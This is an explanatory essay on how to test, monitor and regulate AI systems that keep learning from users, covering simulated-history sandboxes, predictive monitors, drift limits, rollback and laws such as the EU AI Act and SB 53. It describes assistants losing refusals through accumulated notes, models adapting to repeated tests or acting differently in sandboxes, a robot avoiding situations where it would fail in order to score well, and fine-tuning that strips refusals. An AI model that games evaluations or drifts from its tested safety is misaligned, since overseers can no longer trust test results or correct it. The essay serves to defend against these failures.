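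*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers treat a safety claim as a conjecture and subject it to severe tests. A severe test is one that the claim would probably fail if it were false. Sending a model a thousand harmful prompts is a fairly severe test of the claim that it refuses such prompts today. It barely tests the claim that the model will still refuse them next month, because the fragile Llama would pass as easily as the ordinary one. A far more severe test of the second claim would be to apply next month's likely update to a copy of the model and send it the same prompts, since an updated copy of the fragile Llama would comply with most of them.

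## How to test a system that keeps learning

Testing an update on a copy is harder when a system learns from its users, because nobody knows in advance what the users will teach it. What the system learns in one session also affects how it behaves in the next, which in turn affects what it learns later. Testers would have to try many different histories of use instead of a single update.

### Simulated histories

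Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that retesting a system after every change would be ideal, but they consider this infeasible for a general-purpose product that learns separately from each user. They propose "trajectory-centred evaluation", where a trajectory is the sequence of behaviours a system passes through as it gains experience. Before release, testers map the behaviours a system could develop and estimate how likely each is. After release, they forecast how each running copy will change.

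The mapping takes place in a "trajectory elicitation sandbox", a controlled environment where many copies of the system learn in parallel. For a coding assistant, with invented numbers, the procedure could look like this:

1. The testers save the release version and make 300 copies of it.
2. They give each copy a different simulated customer, such as a cautious bank, a hurried start-up or a programmer who argues with every refusal.
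3. Each copy works through its sessions and learns from them as it would in real use, whether through context, notes or new weights.
4. After every 20 sessions, the testers save the copy's state, pause its learning and measure its capabilities and propensities.
5. They restore the saved state, switch learning back on and continue.

Testers can write the simulated experience themselves, which lets them compare conditions or imitate an attacker. They can also have other AI models play the users and react to the system's answers. Simulated users are more realistic for the programmer who argues, because a fixed script would continue the argument even if the assistant had already given in. Some systems choose their own tasks, and the sandbox has to allow for that. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) warns that a robot of this kind could get a misleadingly high score on a fixed benchmark by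 avoiding situations where it is likely to fail. A system might also explore differently if it can tell that it is in a sandbox.

For each test, testers record the state a copy was in, the experience it then had, and how it behaved afterwards. They use these records to train a separate program, which Pacchiardi and colleagues call a predictive monitor. After release, the monitor could read the state of one customer's assistant and estimate, for instance, a 20 per cent chance that its refusal rate will fall below a set limit within 50 sessions. It should also warn the developer when a copy is becoming hard to predict. Long forecasts are harder than short ones, partly because the monitor must predict how users will respond to behaviour the system has not yet developed.

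The sandbox is most useful against gradual change in ordinary use, since it shows how often typical histories lead to bad behaviour. The monitor matters more against attackers, who can look for a history the testers never simulated.

### How many histories and prompts a test needs

If 1 per cent of real users' histories would make the assistant harmful, 100 independent simulated histories have a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including no harmful ones. With 300 histories, the chance is 5 per cent. Kaur's calculation for single prompts has the same form, but each sample here is weeks of simulated use. Even if the assistant doesn't become harmful in any of the 300 simulations, nearly 1 per cent of real histories could still be harmful. In a product with a million users, that would be almost 10,000 people.

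The calculation also assumes that the simulated histories are independent and resemble real ones. If one AI model plays all 300 customers, they will probably share its habits, so the testers will learn less from them than from 300 separate customers.

Testers must also be able to detect a change in each copy. If p₁ is the share of safe responses before a change and p₂ the share afterwards, the number of prompts needed for each version is about

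n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two constants set the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent when nothing has changed, and the chance of detecting a real fall at 80 per cent. The table applies the formula to a system that gave safe responses to 97 per cent of prompts at release.

| Safe responses after the change | Size of the fall | Prompts needed per version |
|---|---|---|
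| 96.5% | 0.5 points | about 15,500 |
| 96% | 1 point | about 4,200 |
| 95% | 2 points | about 1,200 |
| 92% | 5 points | about 250 |
| 87% | 10 points | about 90 |

Testing 300 copies ten times each, with 15,500 prompts per test, would take 46.5 million prompts. It would be more practical to test each copy with a few hundred prompts to look for large changes, then combine the results from all the copies to look for a small average change.

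Sending the same prompts to both versions can reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose 1 per cent of answers change from safe to unsafe and 0.5 per cent change from unsafe to safe, so the share of safe answers falls by half a percentage point. About 3,700 prompts would then be enough to detect the fall, because answers that stay the same no longer add noise to the comparison.

This saving depends on how consistently the system answers. If every prompt has a 97 per cent chance of getting a safe response, two runs of the same version will disagree on 5.8 per cent of prompts by luck, and reusing the prompts saves nothing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) therefore recommends running one version repeatedly to measure its normal variation before describing a difference as drift.

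### Small losses that add up

Testers also have to decide which earlier version to compare with. Suppose a company accepts an update if the share of safe responses falls by no more than 0.5 percentage points from the previous version. Twenty updates that each lose 0.5 points would all pass, and together they would lower the share from 97 to 87 per cent. Testing with more prompts would not prevent this, because the rule permits each loss.

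A new drug can win approval by showing that it is not much worse than an existing one. If each later drug only has to meet that standard against the one before it, the quality of approved drugs can slowly decline. Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) investigated whether the same could happen to diagnostic software that its manufacturer keeps updating.

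Researchers simulated a program that decides whether patients have a disease. Its sensitivity is the share of ill patients it identifies, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 points and at least one improved. In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one version to the next. Each update was acceptable under this rule, but after two of them both measures had fallen by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately declined and improved.

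The table shows the program's sensitivity at the end under different approval rules. The results for specificity were nearly the same.

| Each update is compared with | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals improve, then fall and rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no updates allowed) | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

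When the proposed updates were getting worse, comparing them only with the last approved version led to a loss of about 7 points. Comparing them with the original version prevented nearly all of that loss. But comparing with the original did badly in the other simulation, because the original was poor and almost any later version looked acceptable beside it. It led to the approval of about 42 updates, many of them worse than the version they replaced.

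Feng and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each proposal with every version approved so far. This requires many tests, each with some chance of approving a bad update, so their rule also includes an error budget. Starting a test uses part of the budget, and that part becomes available again after a fixed period. The rule worked well in both simulations but was slow to approve real improvements. In a simulation where every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3 per cent under this rule and 79.0 per cent when every update was approved.

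For refusals and other safety behaviour, the original version is a better standard than it was for the poor diagnostic program, because the developer has tested it and found it good enough to release. The comparison also takes few prompts, since about 90 per version would probably reveal the 10-point loss after the 20 updates in the example. If the system has become safer since release, the developer should also compare it with the safest version so far. Otherwise, the system could lose all of that improvement without the developer noticing.

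These error guarantees require a stable population of patients. When Feng and colleagues made the relative quality of the versions change over time, the program ended at 63 per cent sensitivity under the recommended rule, compared with 77 per cent if it had never been updated. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) presents a method that uses incoming data to adjust its level of caution and can withhold a prediction when no version seems reliable. The method needs the correct diagnosis for every patient in the monitoring data. An AI assistant could likewise pass a doubtful request to a person, but its developer often has no reliable record of which past answers were harmful.

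### When tests become training data

Feng and colleagues tested each update only on newly collected patient data. Reusing a test is risky for any product, because developers gradually adjust the product to fit the test. If the product learns from its interactions, the test can also change it directly. Stephanie Chan, in the 2025 keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, warned that models might adapt to repeated evaluations, especially if they receive feedback during the test. Barez raised the same concern about continuous testing.

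Suppose a tester asks the coding assistant for malware, gets it, and replies with a complaint. The assistant may save a note never to answer that question again, and the next test will show an improvement even if the assistant still answers similar questions. It could also learn a more general lesson, such as to be careful whenever requests are formally worded and arrive in a systematic order. Barez notes that this requires no intention to deceive, since tests may be worded differently from ordinary requests.

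Pausing a system's learning during a test prevents it from learning directly from that test. Das and colleagues switched learning off for their safety tests and never showed the agents their safety scores. A tester can also test a copy and delete it afterwards, so that nothing from the test reaches the system in use.

The scores can still influence later versions because the developer uses them to decide which updates to keep. Suppose 20 candidate versions all give safe responses 97 per cent of the time. If the developer tests each with 1,000 prompts and releases the one with the highest score, that score will be about 98 per cent, with the extra percentage point due to luck. Repeating this with the same prompts will also tend to favour versions that happen to handle those prompts well. A final test with new prompts would give an unbiased estimate of how often the released version responds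 safely.

Pausing learning also makes the test less realistic. In use, an assistant could write a bad note to its notes file partway through a long task and act on it later, but a test that blocks writing to the file would miss this. Testers cannot switch off learning from context within a conversation, because the model reads the earlier questions before it answers the next one. They can start a fresh copy for each question, but would then miss any effect of the conversation.

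*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, sensibly recommends testing every update on a fixed set of prompts and on a fresh set that reflects changing use. The fixed set makes versions comparable. If scores rise on the fixed set but stay level on the fresh one, the system or its developer has probably adapted to the test.

Frequent testing also takes a lot of computation. Chan imagines each of the 500 largest American companies having its own model, updated every minute. That would produce 720,000 versions a day. Testing each with 15,500 prompts would take about 11 billion prompts a day, so most checks would have to use much less computation.

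Chan suggested two kinds of check that take few resources. Small classifiers that read a model's internal activity can detect problems about as well as a language model that reads its answers, with a fraction of the computation. Metamorphic tests check whether answers stay consistent when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey the traffic laws equally by day and by night, and testers can check this even after the laws change, without a new list of correct answers. However, a car that breaks the laws equally by day and by night would also pass. Chan expected such methods to be insufficient and noted that nobody had yet applied them to systems that keep learning.

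### Why forecasts may fail

Testing enough histories would not guarantee good forecasts. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two possible obstacles, both from the mathematics of systems that change over time.

The first problem is sensitivity to small differences. A monitor can learn from sandbox examples only if similar copies with similar experience go on to behave similarly. In a chaotic system they don't, because small differences grow exponentially. Suppose two copies of an assistant differ by one part in a million on some measure of behaviour, and the difference doubles with every session. After 20 sessions it is about a million times larger, and one copy's behaviour on that measure no longer helps predict the other's. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten sessions. Weather forecasters face this problem even though they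 understand the physics of the atmosphere well.

Testers can look for chaos by giving two nearly identical copies the same experience and seeing whether they diverge. One diverging pair shows that the problem exists, but even if every tested pair stays together, copies could still diverge in cases the testers have not tried.

The sandbox could still be useful if the learning turned out to be chaotic. Testers might be able to estimate what share of assistants will turn out badly, even if they can't predict what one customer's assistant will become, provided that the simulated histories resemble the real ones. Similarly, weather records show roughly how many wet days to expect next July, although nobody can forecast which days they will be.

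The other obstacle undermines even that estimate. A system may have several stable end states, called attractors, and the one it reaches can depend on where it starts and what happens to it. Suppose a customer-service agent learns from its own past decisions. When it grants fewer than 20 per cent of improper refund requests, its memory pushes the rate down towards zero, and when it grants more, up towards 100 per cent. Copies that start at 10 per cent and meet ordinary customers will all settle near zero, so testers could run thousands of them and never see the other outcome. But a few very insistent customers, or an attacker acting deliberately, could push one copy past 20 per cent, and its rate would then keep rising after they had gone.

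Testers can reduce the risk of missing an end state by starting some copies from unusual states instead of always using the release version, but they cannot prove that they have found them all. Random variation may help a system leave a bad end state, but users who reward the bad behaviour may keep it there.

Pacchiardi and colleagues call both problems plausible for AI systems and leave it to experiments to establish how common they are. There is some evidence for end states, such as the characteristic styles Ko and Geiping observed when models talked to each other. Dongre and colleagues found that drift often levelled off over short conversations, which suggests that differences do not always keep growing. Neither experiment followed a system that learned over months.

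### Designing systems that are easier to predict

Developers could also avoid these problems by choosing learning methods that are easier to test. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest four approaches.

One is a contractive update rule, which brings two copies closer together whenever they have the same experience. A simple version halves the old state and adds the new experience to it. If two copies start 8 units apart, the gap shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1, so small errors in measuring the starting state soon stop mattering. But the system also forgets. After ten updates, a lesson has less than a thousandth of its original influence, even if it is one the system should keep, such as a customer's coding standard. Predictable behaviour can also be bad, since all the copies could settle in the same harmful state.

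Another approach is to choose what motivates the system to explore. A system that seeks novelty will visit states that testers might otherwise miss, but its path is harder to predict. One that avoids surprises is steadier but may get stuck in an end state.

The remaining suggestions limit learning directly. Gated adaptation stops a system from accumulating more experience than the monitor's forecasts can reliably cover. If forecasts are reliable for 50 sessions, the developer could require a new test or a reset after the 50th. A circuit breaker pauses learning, or returns the system to an earlier state, when the monitor detects that the system is becoming unpredictable or entering unfamiliar conditions. Both methods work only if the monitor can detect when its own forecasts are poor, and developers would have to adopt them voluntarily.

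Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that chaos and multiple end states may be unavoidable for any general-purpose learner, but argue that only experiments of the kind they propose could show this. That is a good reason to run the experiments, but not to rely on the method in the meantime.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider whether output filters would be enough. Filters can still block clearly harmful answers, but a filter designed for the release version may miss a problem that developed later. This argument is most convincing for behaviour that looks harmless in any single answer, such as an agent's failure to ask for confirmation when it used to. Another objection is that users already build their own agents around a model, so no developer can test them all. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this and see their method as one part of testing such agents.

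### What researchers have built so far

Nobody has yet built the complete system of sandbox and monitor, but parts of it exist. The experiments by Das and colleagues come close to a small sandbox, because the agents learned from simulated tasks and stopped learning for the tests. But each sequence contains only five learning tasks before the safety tests, so the experiments provide little evidence about months of use.

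Most other benchmarks that follow agents over time measure how well the agents learn. Jiang and colleagues' benchmark records success and token use on sequences built from 32 basic tasks, but not whether the agent becomes less safe. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares six similar benchmarks with its own, EvoPathBench, which examines how agents build up saved memories and skills.

Forecasting has made less progress. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite as an early example Bigelow and colleagues' formula for predicting changes within a session. No one has shown comparable forecasts for an agent's notes or for weights that change in use. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two related methods. One uses smaller or partly trained models to predict which texts a larger model will memorise. The other estimates the risk of harmful behaviour over up to a thousand times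 as many queries as researchers tested. These methods forecast the result of a planned training run or the rare failures of an existing model. A monitor for a system that keeps learning would also have to account for users who react to what the system does.

Researchers have made more progress on checking individual updates before an agent keeps them. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) treats each lesson an agent draws from its experience as a hypothesis. The agent saves the lesson only after tests check whether it helps on further tasks, whether any cases prove it wrong, and whether it damages existing skills. A note that early refunds please customers might pass the first test but fail the second if the testers include a purchase that is too old for a refund.

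Such checks can miss harm that the score doesn't measure. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simple simulated world in which an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing some sushi on a conveyor belt. Four updates all earned 50 points in five steps, but two knocked the sushi out of place. No rule based only on points and steps can tell these updates apart, however strict it is.

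One method for checking a proposed update looks for a second update that has exactly the same score but behaves most differently. It runs both from the same starting state, and a language model judges whether the proposed update is riskier. The model judges the pair in both orders, because the order can affect its answer. If there is no suitable alternative, the agent does not save the proposed update.

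Duan and colleagues let 464 simple programs update themselves ten times. With the usual check, 30.39 per cent became less safe at some point, compared with 0.43 per cent under the new method, which still kept about 90 per cent of the safe updates available. However, the programs were small enough for the researchers to try every possible update. In 176 customer-service conversations with memories written in ordinary language, violations fell only from 40 to 34, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The method also judges an update only against an alternative, and both could be harmful.

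### Fine-tuning a copy as a stress test

Developers can already fine-tune a copy of a model before release to learn what it could become, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Simulated histories differ mainly by including how a changed system changes its users' next requests, which one round of fine-tuning leaves out. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that current practice also ignores specific information about how people will use a system. This is only partly convincing, because a developer can choose training data that resemble the expected use.

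Fine-tuning is a good way to estimate the limit of a model's capabilities. If experts deliberately train a model to help with a dangerous task and it still performs badly, ordinary users are unlikely to teach it that skill by accident. Fine-tuning is much less useful for estimating propensities. Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples, so a developer who finds that training can make a model harmful still knows very little about whether ordinary use will make it harmful.

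Developers could also inspect the data a system is about to learn from. This would catch obvious problems, but Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Drift limits, logs and rollback

Barez suggests requiring a deployed system to stay within a measurable distance of the version that testers examined, and automatically re-evaluating it if it moves too far. The limit should apply to behaviour rather than the weights, so the developer needs a way to measure how much behaviour has changed.

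*RADE* offers a simple measure. It sorts a system's responses into types, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person, and calculates

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_(t+1)(x)]

where g_t(x) is the type of response that version t gives to request x. If an update turns 1 per cent of refusals and answers from safe to unsafe and another 0.5 per cent the other way, and each of these changes the type of response, D is 1.5 per cent. A high value is not necessarily bad, since the update may have corrected mistakes, but it tells the developer which requests to examine. The measure cannot detect a change within one type, such as an answer that is still an answer but now contains insecure code.

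An average can also hide a rare but serious change. If one request in 1,000 concerns weapons and an update makes the system answer all of those instead of declining, D rises by only 0.1 percentage points. A developer would need a separate limit for each kind of dangerous request. Because D compares consecutive versions, it also has the same weakness as the approval rule that led to bio-creep. The limit Barez describes avoids this weakness because it is based on the change from the tested version.

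Barez also proposes detailed logs of what a system has learned, which can help explain harm but not prevent it. Das and colleagues could attribute failures to learning in general but not to a particular note, because this would require a comparison agent that differed only in that note. With a complete log and a saved starting state, a developer could create such an agent by replaying the original agent's history without the note. This would take several runs to give a clear answer because the outputs are partly random. The developer would also have to protect the large amount of private user information in the log.

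A developer who saves each version of a system can undo a bad change. If a fault persists once it has appeared, a developer with 1,000 saved versions can find the first faulty one in about ten tests by testing the middle version, discarding half of the range and repeating. Duan and colleagues' method records the state before each update, restores it if a later check finds a violation, and repeats the safety checks before the agent continues. They switched rollback off in their ten-update experiment, so the good result is evidence for checking updates in advance but doesn't show that rollback works.

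Rollback also works only after someone notices the fault, which may take a while if it is one that users like, such as flattery.

### Tracking internal features

Tests of behaviour can only sample the possible prompts, so Barez suggests also looking inside the model to see whether the parts responsible for safe behaviour survive each update. He compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected after someone has modified the engine. If researchers knew which 50 features produce a model's refusals, they could check them after every update instead of sending thousands of prompts. They might also see the features weakening before the model began to comply with harmful requests.

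*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a medical model that, after fine-tuning, advised people with urgent symptoms to wait before seeking help. The researchers compared the model before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into features people can interpret. Features related to acute injuries and some kinds of chest pain had become less active, while one related to diet and long-term risk had become more active. They also traced the change to training examples that recommended delay. They already knew which behaviour had changed, so their task was easier than discovering an unknown change from the features alone.

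*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains models to describe in words how fine-tuning has affected their safety. The study covers 213 fine-tuned models and 13 categories of safety behaviour, and includes side effects the developer did not intend. The paper presents the method as a lightweight first check before a full evaluation. That seems the right use for it, since a model's account of itself could be wrong.

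Barez calls tracking features through learning an unsolved research problem. A system's internal activity could change while its behaviour stays the same, as with representational drift in mice, so a monitor that reacted to every change could raise many false alarms. It could also miss real problems if misalignment returned through unmonitored features, as apparently happened in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment.

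Safe behaviour might be easier to protect if it were kept separate from what the system learns. Barez proposes dividing a model into a stable part that contains the safety behaviour and a flexible part that learns from use. Chan describes a similar idea, borrowed from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who pictured a person's beliefs as a web with firmly held ones at the centre and easily revised ones at the edge. Such a separation is still a research direction, since even the small sets of extra weights that developers train with LoRA affect every answer.

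## When laws and developers require a changed system to be tested again

A developer can run trial updates and simulated histories at any time, but laws and company policies determine when it must. These rules differ in what counts as a change, who decides whether one has happened, and what must happen next.

An invented case shows where the rules on retesting are clear and where they aren't. Suppose an assistant declines 95 per cent of improper requests when its developer tests it for release. Its weights never change, but it saves notes about each user. Six months later, it declines only 70 per cent of the same requests from some users, because its notes describe them as professionals who dislike being refused.

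### Medical devices with approved plans for change

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This rule is awkward for manufacturers that hope to retrain their software every few months. In 2019 the FDA suggested that manufacturers could describe future changes and have them approved along with the device. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022. *Continual Learning in Medical Devices* (Vokinger, Feuerriegel and Kesselheim, 2021) discusses the FDA's plans for devices that continue to learn.

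The FDA explained how to draw up such a "predetermined change control plan" in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and issued the current version in August 2025. Both versions recommend a plan in three parts. The first part lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second sets out how it will collect data and retrain, test and release the software, including the scores a new version must reach. The third is an assessment of the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each one.

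Suppose a company sells software that detects irregular heartbeats in adults, and its plan allows retraining on new recordings from the same sensor. The 2024 guidance would treat later changes to the software roughly as follows.

| Change | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| It retrains the software, and the new version passes the tests in the plan | Record the change, update the labelling as planned and release it |
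| It retrains the software, but the new version misses a required score | Keep it off the market, or probably apply for a new authorisation |
| It wants to offer the software for children, which the plan doesn't cover | Probably apply for a new authorisation |
| It wants to loosen the required scores in the plan | Generally apply for a new authorisation |

The company is the first to decide whether a change fits the plan. It has a strong reason to be careful, because a device changed in breach of its plan generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seek to have it seized.

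Fixed scores also give some protection against bio-creep. If every version must detect at least 90 per cent of irregular heartbeats, a long series of small losses can't take the software below that level, although it could still slip from 96 per cent to 90. The law also limits bio-creep from one product to the next. Many devices reach the market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan. A changed version can be used for the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

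The guidance covers software that updates itself automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". The manufacturer must state how often updates will happen and whether all devices will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital or patient. The FDA suggests setting boundaries on automatic updates and discussing them with the agency before applying. It also prefers a short list of specific, testable changes. A manufacturer can therefore get approval for software that learns within known limits, but would struggle to get it for software that learns whatever its users teach it.

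Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the FDA had authorised these plans through all three of its main routes to market. But according to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), only 2 per cent of AI devices approved by the FDA had reported an update with new data. The old approval rules may have discouraged updates, though manufacturers may also have lacked suitable data or not reported the updates they made.

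If the assistant in the invented case were a medical device, perhaps one that declines to suggest unsafe doses, the guidance would leave unclear whether its notes count as a change. Much of the guidance concerns changes to the AI model, which here stays the same. But it also covers adaptation to individual patients and devices that change continuously with new data, which describes the notes quite well. A careful manufacturer would include the memory in its plan and limit it, for example by letting notes record a patient's language but not affect when the assistant refuses, and would then need to show that the limit works. A rule about what the notes may contain would not be enough, because Liang and colleagues found that even notes about trivial programming chores could lead agents to skip important checks.

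The FDA may yet give a clearer answer, because in August 2026 it asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to test them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The proposal would assess a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Under that approach, losing the ability to refuse unsafe requests would matter more in an assistant that can place clinical orders than in one that only explains a leaflet, whichever part of the system had changed.

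### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help select job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. For recruitment software, the provider does this check itself.

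Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes the provider determined in advance, assessed and documented don't count as substantial modifications. As with the FDA, a provider can avoid a new assessment by planning the change. The European exception is looser because the provider of recruitment software writes and approves its own plan.

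Suppose the assistant screens job applicants and has stopped declining requests to reject people because of their age. This could certainly affect compliance, but it is less clear whether saving a note is "a change to an AI system" or just the system working as designed. One of the Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", wording that fits changes to memory as well as changes to weights.

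If notes do count, the provider might reply that it described the memory feature in its documentation. But the exception covers predetermined changes to the system "and its performance", so a provider that had planned for notes but not for a 25-point fall in refusals would have a weak case. This seems the better reading, though the text isn't explicit.

The provider has other duties even if no new assessment is due. Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. An assistant that records its own lenient decisions and then copies them is a clear example. Article 72 requires providers to monitor how high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime. A provider that did this properly should notice the missing refusals.

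These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Providers have at least a year to decide how to describe memory in their first assessments.

### General-purpose models and computing thresholds

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Their providers must keep technical documentation up to date. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

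A company that modifies someone else's model can become its provider and take on these duties. Guidelines from the European Commission in 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The rule is easy to apply, but computing power is a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning a model of 100 billion weights on ten examples of 200 tokens, with five passes through the data, would take about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be more than 500 million times as high. Qi, Zeng and colleagues needed only ten examples to remove most of a model's refusals. A company could do the same and remain far below the threshold, and the notes in the invented case involve no training at all.

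California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. The law doesn't set a threshold for substantial modification, but it requires large developers to explain in a published framework how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report.

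Outsiders can at least hold a developer to a definition it has published. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is the company's framework under the Californian law and also summarises its approach to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It lists occasions for updating a report on models covered by the EU Act, but has no separate test for "substantially modified" in California. A reader can guess that the company would use similar criteria in both places.

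As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows the Californian law. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Both states regulate the model, and in the invented case the developer has already reported on that model, so the notes would probably not require a new report in either state. If the lost refusals contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would have to report the incident, but a test at that point would be too late to prevent it.

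### What prompts developers to test again

OpenAI's framework comes closer to covering memory than the state laws do. The company commits to reassessing a model and updating its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further post-training that materially changes what the model can do, riskier uses or integrations into OpenAI's systems, and serious incidents. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risks have changed.

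The framework doesn't mention memory. Adding a memory feature to a product could count as a riskier integration. The slow accumulation of notes after the feature has launched is harder to fit into the framework, because no new launch or update prompts a review. Someone would have to notice the change and then judge it material.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and the change in the invented case takes the same length of time. However, OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The assistant in the invented case has the same capabilities as at release, and only its propensity to refuse has changed. On a literal reading, the first exception would therefore apply and OpenAI would check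 no further. OpenAI could still act under its more general commitment, but the exception would be better if it also required that the model's propensities had not materially changed.

Whether the framework applies also depends on what the assistant stops refusing to do. The framework concerns cyberattacks, weapons that could kill many people, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it focuses on harm as severe as 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in one incident. It might cover an assistant that gradually became willing to write malware, but it would not cover one that began to approve improper refunds, however many it approved.

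Other developers have used numerical triggers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in a model's "effective compute", a measure of computing power that also accounts for better methods, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised these policies. Numerical triggers make it harder to postpone a test by arguing about what is material, but these mainly tracked how a model improved. Notes that helped the model with difficult tasks might have counted as a similar improvement, but not notes that only made it refuse less.

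Anthropic now also publishes periodic risk reports on its models. These reports can cover memory without anyone having to decide that the system has changed, as long as their writers examine the system with its memory in use.

OpenAI has added reviews earlier in a model's life. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes three stages. Researchers first keep a model in a sealed environment. Staff may then use it while the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. Finally, the company releases it with protections against misuse and misalignment. The model must pass one review before staff use and another before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI hopes this documentation will develop into "safety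 cases", the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power companies make about risk, but concedes that such rigorous arguments are harder to make about AI models.

These reviews address a gap, since a model can do damage while its developer is still training it. They help less in the invented case, because the assistant passed every review before it saved its first note and will not face another. Only the monitoring after release could catch a later change in its behaviour.

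The developer makes most of these decisions itself. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an older policy that the company uses alongside its new one, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The people who decide whether a change is material therefore work for the company that would bear the cost of a new test.

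### Models as moving targets

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, an essay for Lawfare, Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that systems that learn from their users would undermine much of this regulation. Laws such as the AI Act and SB 53 treat a model as an identifiable product and base the decision to regulate it on the computing power used to train it. If each user's copy develops differently, there will be at least as many models as users, and regulators will no longer be able to tell from the original training which of them are dangerous. Wilf-Townsend thinks this could end the model-based approach.

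That conclusion may be too strong. A threshold based on the original training would still identify the developers whose models start out most powerful, and a small model is unlikely to become a frontier one through a few months of office work. The threshold would be much less useful for deciding which copies need a new test, a problem the AI Act and SB 53 already have.

His argument about responsibility is harder to answer. He imagines a developer that takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and the product learns from an insurance agent's long use until it begins to discriminate illegally. The agent caused the change without intending it and had little chance of detecting it. The developer had the expertise but no longer controlled the product. AI companies now have both expertise and control, which makes them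 obvious targets for regulation, but if models learned from users, developers would keep the expertise and lose the control.

Some lawyers would rather regulate companies than models, by examining how a developer manages risk in general. Wilf-Townsend points out that this also works less well if the important changes happen after the product has left the developer. A company that hosts every user's copy on its own computers can still monitor and reset them, but it may not know that copies have changed if they learn on users' machines.

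Wilf-Townsend was writing about learning in the weights, and treated memory as a feature companies already offered. But his insurance example would work just as well with notes. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, whoever makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. In the recruitment case, the recruiters complained about refusals, the assistant wrote the notes, and the developer built an assistant that writes notes. The Act doesn't make clear which of them, if any, made the modification.

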